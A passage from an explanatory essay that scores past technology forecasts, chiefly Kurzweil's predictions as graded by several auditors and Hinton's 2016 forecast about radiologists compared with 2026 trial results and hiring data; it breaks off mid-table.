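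Some scientists with good credentials were skeptical. Shannon was probably more eminent than Simon or Minsky in the early 1960s, and although he had signed the Dartmouth proposal, he wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. At a panel discussion in 1961, John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Labs, began by admitting that he was no expert on computers. McCarthy and Minsky tried to win him over, and Minsky said he would bet that the IBM 704 could eventually read even handwriting faster than a person. "These are nice bets," Pierce answered, "but how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

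Muehlhauser considered whom he would have believed at the time. With fewer than 15 hours of reading, and conversations mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, he thinks he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours of reading, his views would probably have been close to Shannon's and Pierce's, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. But he made that guess in 2016, when he already knew what had happened.

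## Ray Kurzweil, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Michio Kaku: the audited futurists

Simon and Minsky each made only a handful of dated forecasts, too few for a meaningful hit rate, but the inventor Ray Kurzweil has made hundreds. He invented the first scanner that could read print in any typeface, used it in a reading machine for the blind, and later became a director of engineering at Google. Since 1990 his books have described what machines would do in 2009, 2019, 2029 and beyond. Several people, including Kurzweil, have scored the predictions that have come due, with results ranging from 3% to 94%. Auditors have also scored forecasts by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Michio Kaku.

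### Forecasting from a curve

Kurzweil (2010) writes in *How My Predictions Are Faring* that he started collecting data on technology around 1980 because most inventions fail from bad timing, and he wanted to design products for the world that would exist when he finished them. He found that the amount of computation a dollar buys had grown exponentially since the US census of 1890, the first to use machines, and that wars and recessions hardly showed in the curve.

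Kurzweil calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns. People use the latest technology to build the next one, so progress accelerates. Any single technology eventually levels off, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s when engineers could no longer shrink them. Researchers then look for a replacement, and the overall curve continues through transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil restricts the law to information technologies, because storing or moving a bit takes almost no material. He thinks critics who ask why razors don't have eight blades yet have missed this restriction.

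If computation per dollar doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. If the doubling time is one year, it grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty. If the doubling time is eighteen months, it grows about a hundredfold in ten years and ten-thousandfold in twenty. So a forecaster who assumes one year when the true figure is eighteen months will overestimate computation per dollar by a factor of about 10 after ten years and about 100 after twenty.

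The method's strength is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much computation intelligence takes and still get the date right to within a decade or two, as long as computation is the only thing missing. If a task needs F times as much computation per dollar as today's machines provide, and computation per dollar doubles every T years, the wait is T × log₂F years. Underestimating F by a factor of 1,000 makes the wait only about ten doublings longer than forecast, which is ten years when T is one year.

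Kurzweil goes further and says that the doubling time keeps shrinking. The programmer Dan Luu, who audited a list of well-known futurists in 2022, thinks the evidence for this was weak because the shape of Kurzweil's curve depended heavily on one data point from before silicon chips. By about 2000, chip engineers expected smaller transistors to stop bringing the usual speed gains, and undergraduates were learning this in class. Kurzweil missed it because he looked at the curve instead of the engineering.

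Luu also accuses him of rounding up. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by "almost a half a year every year" and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. At the time, it was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

Armstrong and colleagues judge the method more favourably, at least for computing. They reject the law as an explanation of biological evolution and human history, where an asteroid or an ancient Greek industrial revolution could easily have changed the dates. But they find it hard to imagine a technological civilisation over the last fifty years without exponential growth in computing, since that growth had already continued through several changes of hardware.

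### Where cheap computation fails to become a product

Even a perfectly accurate curve would only show how much computation people will be able to afford. Someone still has to find a method that turns that computation into a useful ability, a company has to build a product, and people have to want it.

Speech recognition was delayed because researchers lacked the necessary methods. Kurzweil founded a company in 1982 to build a voice-activated typewriter and expected to have one by 1985. Luu dates usable speech-to-text to about 2013, when researchers applied deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), and even then users had to make major corrections. The new systems needed far more computation than a 1985 computer could supply, but they also needed new ideas, which can't be predicted from trends in the price of computing.

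Kurzweil forecast that in 2009 cars would drive themselves on intelligent roads, mainly on long-distance routes. This depended on governments rebuilding highways as well as on computers, and governments had little reason to rebuild them before the cars existed. Developers eventually put the sensors and the intelligence in the car instead.

Some forecasts get the technology right but overestimate how much people want it. Luu's example is the business writer Patrick Dixon, who correctly predicted in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper and concluded that by 2005 homes would have a huge number of them. Video calls could have replaced most business meetings years before 2020, but most people preferred to meet in person and did so until the pandemic prevented it. Some of Kurzweil's false predictions about remote teaching and meetings then became true within a few months. *Assessing Kurzweil's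 1999 predictions for 2019* sensibly told its raters to ignore the effects of Covid-19.

Kurzweil's method therefore supports capability forecasts much better than deployment forecasts. Yet many of his predictions for 2009 are deployment forecasts, because they are about what "most" people will have or "routinely" use.

### Kurzweil's marks and the volunteers' marks

Kurzweil published his predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and has since graded them twice. The science journalist John Rennie reports the first result, from January 2010, in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). Of 108 predictions, Kurzweil judged 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Together these make up 94% of the total.

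By October Kurzweil had counted 147 predictions in the same book. He marked 115 entirely correct (78%), 12 essentially correct (8%), 17 partially correct (12%) and 3 wrong (2%). The first two groups add up to the 86% that his admirers usually quote. One admirer, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, called the record "stunning".

Kurzweil complained, with some justice, that his critics picked out his failures. One had listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored the rest. Stuart Armstrong, who led the 2014 study of famous AI predictions, avoided this problem by having volunteers assess the whole chapter on 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) describes how he split the chapter into 172 statements and asked for help on Reddit and LessWrong, a forum for people interested in rationality and AI. Eighteen people offered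 and nine took part. Each received the statements in a different random order and marked as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false. One marked all 172, and the nine together made 531 judgments.

He was lenient about dates and told raters to count a statement as true if it had come true in the United States by 2011. He was strict about wording and told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. He also asked them to consider whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from the belief, and not to penalise statements for being trivial.

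In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 that Kurzweil made in the same book. Thirty-four people returned marks, and 24 of them marked every statement, for a total of 3,078 judgments.

| Judgment | Predictions for 2009 (9 raters) | Predictions for 2019 (34 raters) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 27% | 12% |
| Weakly true | 15% | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 11% | 10% |
| Weakly false | 14% | 15% |
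| False | 32% | 52% |

Of the 531 judgments for 2009, 228 (43%) were true or weakly true. (Armstrong gives 42%, apparently from adding the rounded figures.) For 2019 the share was about 24%. Compounding errors in a growth rate would be expected to cause such a drop, but the later predictions were also bolder. They included computers made of carbon nanotubes, and virtual reality so convincing that people preferred it for sex. All 34 raters agreed on only five statements, which they marked false.

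The result also depended on who did the marking. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia marked the 2009 statements without randomisation. Armstrong reports in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 30% of the group's marks were "true" or "weakly true" and 57% were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong's own marks, for a random sample of ten predictions, were the most favourable. He rated five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify the last one.

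Most of the gap between Kurzweil's 86% and the 43% from Armstrong's raters must come from how people read the predictions. Lateness explains little of it. Kurzweil gave himself credit for 12 predictions that were still a year or two away, but he would have 78% without them, and Armstrong's raters also allowed two extra years. Leaving out the statements the raters couldn't decide on raises their figure only to 48%.

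### One prediction about cables

The twelfth prediction on Kurzweil's list for 2009 is that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" communicate over short-distance wireless.

Kurzweil marked the prediction correct. He pointed to the growing use of Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, and noted that he hadn't said the cables would already be gone. Armstrong looked around his cable-filled office and called the prediction weakly true, because wireless parts were more common than before but not ubiquitous. One of his readers then checked the five devices separately and agreed with Kurzweil about microphones, but found that almost all displays and most mice, printers and keyboards were wired. Luu marked the prediction false and added that cables hadn't come close to disappearing even in 2022.

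None of them disputed the facts. Kurzweil took the first sentence as a claim about a trend, which would have been true even if the share of wired mice had fallen only from 95% to 90%. Armstrong's reader took the second sentence as a description of what the devices do. Counting the paragraph as one prediction and reading it Kurzweil's way gives a score of 1 out of 1, while counting each device gives 1 out of 5. The second reading seems closer to what a customer in 1999 would have understood, because wireless mice were already on sale and a forecast that they would become more common would have had little value.

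Kurzweil defends many other predictions in a similar way. He wrote that callers would "commonly" use translation software to speak with people in other languages. When critics objected, he answered that several translation apps had come out by December 2009, though he admits none was on sale in June. He also wrote that people would use displays built into eyeglasses, and cited some military units and a few products in Japan as evidence. In both cases he had predicted that people would use a technology, then offered the existence of a product as proof. He marked his prediction that people would have "at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies" essentially correct by counting the printer on the desk and the separate processors inside each chip.

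Rennie found the same habit in a 2005 talk, in which Kurzweil said, "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that small devices would do the work of computers, it was already true when he said it, because smartphones had been on sale for years. Rennie also thinks people give Kurzweil too much credit for predicting, in 1990, a society that used computer networks for everyday tasks. In 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

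The volunteers could be wrong too. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil's best reply would be that the volunteers didn't know how widely some technologies were used. The commenter proposed showing them Kurzweil's arguments to see whether their ratings changed, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### His forecasts about AI

Most of these statements are about gadgets, classrooms or medicine, but some are directly about AI. The table scores the main ones by their wording, as of December 2026.

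| Forecast | Made | Deadline | Verdict | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the world chess champion | 1990 | 1998 | On time (1997) | 0.9 |
| People commonly use translating telephones | 1999 | 2009 | Late (about 2018) | about 1.9 |
| People create most text by dictation | 1999 | 2009 | Not met | above 2.7 |
| Driverless cars on intelligent highways | 1999 | 2009 | Not met | above 2.7 |
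| Neural networks and genetic algorithms are in wide use | 1999 | 2019 | On time for neural networks | at most 1 |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2002 | 2029 | Open | none yet |

Kurzweil's chess forecast was more accurate than Simon's, which was off by 30 years for the same event. Luu gives Kurzweil's deadline as 2000 instead of 1998, but the forecast was right either way. Kurzweil had the advantage of writing when chess programs were already strong, so he had an actual trend to extrapolate.

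Kurzweil's forecast about neural networks is probably his best. In 1999, most AI researchers did not expect much from these programs, which learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. By 2019 they ran speech recognition, translation and image search, and today's chatbots are neural networks too. Genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions, never became nearly as important. Because the prediction joined the two technologies with "and", Luu marked all of it false. That is consistent with his rules, but an investor who believed the prediction in 1999 and put half their money into each technology would have done very well.

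A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* wrote in 2020 that Kurzweil had been much better on software than on hardware and biology. If so, his overall hit rate understates his accuracy on AI. But the comment isn't a systematic count, and his failed forecast about dictation was also about software.

Kurzweil's most famous forecast is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it, with the winnings going to charity. The bet has three years left to run. Language models already pass for people in short written conversations, but the two men negotiated much stricter rules, with interviews that last for hours. A model would also have to hide its strengths, since no person answers questions on every subject within seconds.

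Kurzweil usually presents passing the test as a sign of human-level intelligence. His forecast of that broader achievement looks far more plausible now than in 2010, when Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers considered the timeline highly unrealistic. The heads of several AI companies have since given similar or earlier dates. As with Minsky's 1967 forecast, though, the verdict may well depend on how strict the judge is.

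Kurzweil seems to have been wrong, however, about how researchers would build the AI. He expected them to reverse-engineer the human brain and work from what they found. Language models came from training large networks on text, with little help from brain scans. The growth in computing power that he projected mattered more than his account of how people would use it.

Kurzweil has also said in advance how he would like people to judge a near miss. In a film he made, the computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kapor wins the bet, but Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct, given that Kapor's side expected it to take centuries or never happen. He has a point over this distance, because a wait of 31 years instead of 27 gives a timing ratio of 1.15, which most people would call a good forecast. The same four-year delay on a ten-year forecast gives a ratio of 1.4, so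 the argument is much weaker for his predictions for 2009.

If Kurzweil is usually right but early, his old predictions should keep coming true. Armstrong suggests checking the predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case Kurzweil is a decade too optimistic, and in 2039, in case everything takes twice as long as he expects. His score can hardly fall, because most predictions that come true will stay true.

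### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Kurzweil is famous for his predictions, so he is a poor guide to how well thoughtful people predict in general. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, looked for people whose fame had nothing to do with being right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered them being called the "Big Three" of science fiction. He then asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to grade their predictions.

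Arb left out their fiction. It found digital copies of about a third of their non-fiction (475 files of books, essays and interviews) and pulled out predictions by searching for typical phrases and by reading. Contractors helped to mark hundreds of these predictions as right, wrong, or in between (ambiguous or a near miss). They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already known, to 5, for something no existing trend suggested. The work took about eight weeks, and Arb offered readers $5 for each spreadsheet cell it corrected at their prompting.

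Asimov was right about half the time, often on detailed predictions that weren't obvious. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but Karnofsky found his successes less impressive, and many of his predictions were about the details of rocketry. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his correct predictions were very safe, such as that nobody would invent time travel. He also predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold and in another that they would have conquered it. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

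Asimov's best-known forecasts about robots come from a 1964 essay about the world of 2014. He expected robots to exist but wrote that they would "neither be common nor very good in 2014". He was right, and the forecast was unusually modest for its time. Simon had predicted a computer chess champion by 1967, and Minsky would later write that AI would be "substantially" solved within a generation.

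Asimov also predicted that designers would be putting much effort into vehicles with robot brains, and by 2014 they were. His forecast about work was less accurate. He expected machines to do all but a few routine jobs better than people could, but in 2014 people were still cleaning hotel rooms, picking fruit and answering phones.

### Luu's audit

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. A prediction with several parts counted as correct only if every part was right. He left out predictions that said only that something "may" happen.

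Luu assessed Kurzweil using Wikipedia's summary of his predictions, the same list Diamandis had cited for the 86% figure. Luu found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. Including some borderline items makes it 7 of 62, or 11%. The correct predictions were mostly dull. One was that the world economy would not collapse, and another was that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, which required only that a slow existing trend continue. Luu gives Kurzweil no extra credit for boldness because the bold predictions weren't the ones that came true.

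Michio Kaku did even worse, with 3%. Kaku is a theoretical physicist who has had a national US radio show since 2006. In *Visions* (1997) he wrote that other forecasters fail because they rely on one person's narrow view, whereas he had interviewed over 150 scientists. He also thought physicists were especially good at predicting the future, and called some of Kurzweil's predictions "preposterous". But he shared Kurzweil's basic assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper at the old rate, and expected a microprocessor to cost a tenth of a cent by 2020. Many of his other predictions depended on this price.

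The 3% covers only the first part of the book, because Luu stopped reading somewhere in the middle. The score would be 6% if a prediction he marked half right were given full credit. Luu marked Kaku's prediction for 2020, "We will speak to our appliances, and they will speak back", as wrong because Kaku implied that such appliances would be everywhere, though Luu thought the direction was good. Millions of people owned talking speakers by 2020, so the prediction was on time as a forecast of capability.

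Luu's marking has weaknesses of its own. He worked alone and relied on someone else's summary of Kurzweil's words. He left several predictions about nanotechnology and flying vehicles unmarked because Kurzweil's accuracy was so low that he didn't care to look them up. A few more successes could easily double the 7% score, though they wouldn't bring it anywhere near 86%.

Luu also wanted to know what good forecasters do differently, and since nobody on his list had forecast well, he added some people he remembered as accurate. One was the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right under the same strict marking. Luu credits Yegge's detailed knowledge of the industry, while the futurists mostly applied one or two big ideas to subjects they knew superficially. Luu may be right, but he compared the futurists with someone he had picked for being accurate,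 and Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead.

### Karnofsky against Luu

Karnofsky and Luu looked at much of the same evidence and came to opposite conclusions. Karnofsky thought the science-fiction writers' record looked fine, and placed Kurzweil's between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu thinks Karnofsky reached this view by rounding up, just as Kurzweil does. The range of scores for Kurzweil shows how much room there is for rounding up.

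| Scorer | Predictions | What counts as a success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | Correct, or will be within a few years | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or will be within a few years | 86% |
| Armstrong's 9 raters | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 43% |
| Armstrong's 9 raters | 172 for 2009 | True | 27% |
| Armstrong's 34 raters | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
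| Armstrong's 34 raters | 105 for 2019 | True | 12% |
| Luu | 59, mostly for 2009 and 2019 | Every part true as written | 7% |
| Luu, from Armstrong's data | 105 for 2019 | Average mark rounds to "true" | 3% |

Luu first objects that Karnofsky counted "weakly true" predictions as successes, arguing that they are false as written. Counting them as false is enough to halve the score for 2019.

He also objects to the 12% figure, which comes from pooling all the raters' judgments. Because some raters skipped statements, he considers the pooled figure meaningless and would instead average the marks for each prediction. On a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false, only 3 of the 105 predictions have an average that rounds to 1.

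Luu seems mostly wrong on this point. The 24 people who marked everything supplied about 80% of the judgments for 2019, and Armstrong found that dropping the four raters who had left gaps didn't change the results. Averaging also distorts the picture, because it pulls every prediction on which raters disagree towards the middle. If eight raters call a prediction true and two call it weakly false, the average is 1.6, and it no longer counts as true. Luu quotes the 3% as the strict score, but his method also reduces the number of Kurzweil's clear failures. It counts only 32 of the predictions, or 30%, as false, compared with 52% of the pooled judgments.

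Luu's criticism of the Arb figures is stronger. Karnofsky left out predictions that Arb had marked as ambiguous or near misses, while Luu would leave out only the ambiguous ones, because he counts near misses as wrong. For a writer with 40 correct predictions, 40 wrong ones and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's rule gives an accuracy of 50% and Luu's gives 40%.

Luu also found entries that were hardly predictions. Arb had marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it consisted mainly of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting. Another said that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity. Arb warned that the predictions were usually very vague. Because the sample includes entries like these, a 50% hit rate is a poor guide to how often the same writers would correctly predict a specific product by a specific year.

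How strictly a grader treats compound predictions probably matters more than any of this. Suppose a prediction has three independent parts, each with a 70% chance of coming true. The forecaster scores 70% on average if each part is marked separately, but only 34% (0.7³) if all three must be right for the prediction to count. Kurzweil likes to add details, so Luu's rule lowers his score a lot and Armstrong's much less, because Armstrong had split the paragraphs into separate statements.

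Nobody has a good baseline for these scores, so calling them "fine" or "bad" is partly a matter of taste. Armstrong argues that even 30% is well above chance, because a detailed prediction can fail in many ways. But a forecaster can raise a hit rate by making safe predictions, or by predicting the same trend several times in different words. One of Armstrong's readers suggested creating a baseline by asking non-experts in advance which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agree with, then comparing the results ten years later.

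Karnofsky and Luu were also asking different questions. Karnofsky was replying to people who say that nobody can know anything about the distant future, and getting a third or a half of hard questions right is enough to answer them. Luu wanted to know whether to believe a particular forecast, and a reader who had planned a business around Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as written would have lost money on most of them. On this evidence, both are right about their own question. Kurzweil's readers learned in 1999 that computers would become small, wireless and able to handle speech, but they would have done well to ignore most of the dates and details.

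Karnofsky also argues that recent forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than Asimov's, because the forecasters spent thousands of hours on them, weighed objections and stated probabilities. The record supports this claim much less well than his earlier one. Luu replies that stated probabilities help only if they come from understanding the subject. He cites a long report on AI timelines that Karnofsky relied on, in which the probability of transformative AI by 2100 ranges from 34% to 88%, depending largely on how much cheaper computation becomes. According to Luu, the report's estimate of that price came from someone who wasn't an expert on chips. If he is right, the report has the same weakness as Kurzweil's books, despite containing far more calculation.

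## Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a leading expert on deep learning, made his most famous forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he compared a working radiologist to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He said that people should "stop training radiologists now" and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes the hedge that many retellings leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

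Hinton had good reason to be confident about image recognition. In 2012 he and two students built a neural network that won the field's main contest by a wide margin. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton were also on stage and that nobody objected to his forecast. Gans found the argument compelling at the time. Hinton has since won a Nobel prize and become better known for warning that AI could wipe out humanity.

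Gans separates Hinton's prediction, which was within his expertise, from his advice about training, which depended on many things outside it. A third claim, that hospitals would stop needing radiologists once software read scans better, connects the two. Some of these claims held up better than others.

| Claim | Type | Verdict in December 2026 | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software will read scans better than radiologists | Capability forecast | Not met for scans in general, though close | 2 or more for five years, 1 or more for ten |
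| Radiologists will not be needed | Consequence forecast | Not met | The same |
| Training should stop | Advice | Unscorable as a forecast, harmful if followed | None |

### Does software read scans better?

The largest randomised test of AI in reading scans is probably the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist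 read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. A high rate suggests that screening is missing tumours.

| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
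| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Newspapers reported a 12% fall in interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and they did. The gain in sensitivity is better evidence of a benefit because it was statistically significant (p = 0.031). According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

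These results are impressive, but they don't test Hinton's claim directly, because a radiologist still read every mammogram. The trial compared radiologists who had software with radiologists who didn't. It suggests that software can replace the second reader for most women, but it doesn't show how well the software would do alone.

A system from the Chinese company Alibaba comes closer to a direct test. *RADAR*, its developers' paper in *Science* (September 2026), describes a model trained on more than 400,000 abdominal CT scans and the doctors' reports on them. The model looks for 146 findings in 18 parts of the body. Earlier attempts had looked at the whole abdomen at once and tended to miss small abnormalities among the healthy tissue. After one of the developers watched radiologists at work and saw that they checked one organ after another, the team had the model locate each organ and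 match it with the sentences about that organ in the report.

The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* that the model did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists in a test on 300 patients. It beat all 15 junior radiologists and 8 of the 11 senior ones. In ordinary practice, the radiologists would also have known the patients' symptoms, history and laboratory results, which would probably have helped them.

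Software had passed radiologists earlier on some narrow tasks. Doctors rarely look for pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, because the tumours are almost invisible on them. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), whose title begins "Hinton was wrong!", describes a 2023 Alibaba model that looks for the cancer on these scans. Among 20,530 patients, it found 31 lesions that doctors had missed.

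General-purpose chatbots still do worse than specialists on hard cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports on RadLE 2.0, a 2026 test of 16 models on 200 cases. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The most accurate model, Gemini 3 Pro, was right almost as often as the radiologists, but the models scored lower because they too often gave wrong diagnoses with confidence. The gap in accuracy is closing fast. In the first version of the test, in September 2025, radiologists were right 83% of the time and the best model about 30%.

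Hinton's five-year forecast clearly failed. The verdict on the ten-year version depends on how much of radiology it has to cover, but "not met" seems fairer, though he may turn out to have been only a few years early. He said "radiologists" without limiting the claim to one part of the body, and no system has been shown to outperform them across everything they read. Software does now beat most radiologists on abdominal CT and at some narrower tasks, so someone who accepts that as enough could call the ten-year forecast on time, with a ratio of about 1.

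Hinton made a second forecast in 2023, when he said that deep learning would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years (2033 to 2038), according to The New Republic. It is too early to judge this forecast, but after the 2026 results it looks more likely to be too cautious than too bold.

### Demand for radiologists in 2025 and 2026

The second claim was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 34,328 practising radiologists in the United States in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022. The number per 100,000 people rose slightly, from 11.1 to 11.5. Counts based on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, are a little lower because they leave out doctors who don't treat Medicare patients. The economist Christoph Herpfer says the number of radiologists has grown by about 10% over the last ten years.

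Employers would like to hire many more radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports 7,469 open job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Mayo Clinic's radiology department uses more than 250 AI models and grew from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400 in 2025.

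Radiologists' caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. The only basis for a current total of exams is a claim by the software firm Rad AI, reported in Imaging Technology News' *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market* (2026), that 80 million exams a year are 20% of the American market. That implies about 400 million exams a year, or more than 10,000 per radiologist.

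A shortage can also come from people leaving. The American College of Radiology found that the share of radiologists who left the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022. Some may have left because they believed Hinton's forecast, but the college suspects burnout. Hospitals tried to replace them, which they would not have done if software had made the job unnecessary.

### Why better reading did not remove the job

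Radiologists spend only about a third of their working time reading scans to diagnose patients, according to the writer Deena Mousa, whom Gans quotes. They spend the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching and checking whether patients need a scan at all. Some also carry out procedures such as biopsies. If software did all of the reading instantly, hospitals would still need two radiologists for every three they have now.

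The savings so far are much smaller. In the RADAR test, AI help cut radiologists' reading time by 30.7%. If they saved that much on every scan, and reading is a third of their work, their total working time per scan would fall by about 10%. Caseloads rose by 25%, and 1.25 × 0.90 is about 1.12, so hospitals would need roughly 12% more radiologists than before, even with the software. (This assumes that the other two-thirds of the work grows in step with the number of scans, which is only roughly true.)

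Most radiologists don't have tools as broad as RADAR. Mousa explains that a typical product does one task on one type of image, such as checking a chest CT for a lung nodule. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of these products to cover even a modest part of a day's work. As of early 2026, American regulators had cleared 1,357 medical devices with AI, 1,041 of them for radiology. The radiology number is so large partly because each device does so little. A company that retrains its model also needs new approval, which slows improvement.

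Narrow tools can even add work. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down everything the software flags and decide which warnings are false.

Payment and liability rules also keep a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. A hospital that let software read alone would lose the fee, however accurate the software was. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a missed diagnosis. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because a faulty model repeats its mistake on every patient and so can harm more people than one careless doctor. According to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*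 (2026), reimbursement determines which imaging tools hospitals widely use, and hospitals are buying AI to add capacity during the shortage, not to replace radiologists.

Finally, when scans become cheaper and faster, doctors order more of them. If each scan takes a radiologist 20% less time, a 25% increase in scans brings total working time back to its original level (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growth in scanning to AI tools that made imaging cheaper. This effect is real but hard to measure, and it probably explains less than the other reasons. The American population was ageing and more people had health insurance, so scanning would have grown anyway.

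People who knew the job foresaw much of this. Soon after the talk, Gans and two other economists examined radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would keep at least five roles in the short and medium term, including choosing the image, interpreting the software's output and overruling it. They were careful not to promise that radiologists would fill those roles.

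Gans now compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine, and argues that other workers should worry less because the profession most exposed to AI is thriving. GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026) makes a similar argument. This inference is weaker than it looks, because until very recently hospitals had no software that could read most scans better than a radiologist. The last ten years therefore mostly show what happens to a job when AI can do small parts of it. They give some evidence about payment rules and rising demand, which would still matter with better software, but little about what hospitals would do with a machine that outperformed every radiologist at every scan.

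### Hinton's concession

In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* adds that he admitted overestimating how quickly the field would change, but still thought he was right about the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy".

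Hinton conceded more about his missed deadline than Simon or Kurzweil did about theirs. He was also right about the direction of the technology. In 2016 software could do very little with a CT scan of the abdomen, and ten years later it outperforms most specialists at reading them.

The defence doesn't work for the other two claims. His clarification is hard to reconcile with his original words, because the coyote stood for people who "work as a radiologist", and he told schools to stop training them. On employment, even the direction of his forecast was wrong, since hospitals now want more radiologists than they did in 2016. As an expert on neural networks, Hinton could reasonably expect people to believe him about images. He had no special knowledge of how hospitals divide up work or how Medicare pays for it, but he sounded just as sure about both.

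### Did he frighten off medical students?

Some students took the warning seriously. The radiologist in training who wrote The New Republic's piece was in college in 2016 and knows "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions.

Surveys suggest that the fear was common. In *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty* (2019), Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 students. Only 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce demand for them. One in six of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said anxiety about AI kept them from considering it. In *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (2020), Sit and colleagues surveyed 484 British students, and 49% said AI made them less likely to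 consider the field. Both surveys relied on volunteers, and students who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. Many of those who felt less likely to choose radiology would not have chosen it anyway.

Students' behavior looks quite different. American doctors train in a specialty through a residency, and a national system matches applicants to places every March. Each figure below is the sum of the first-year and second-year places in diagnostic radiology given in AuntMinnie (2026).

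| Year | Places | Filled | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 | 1 |
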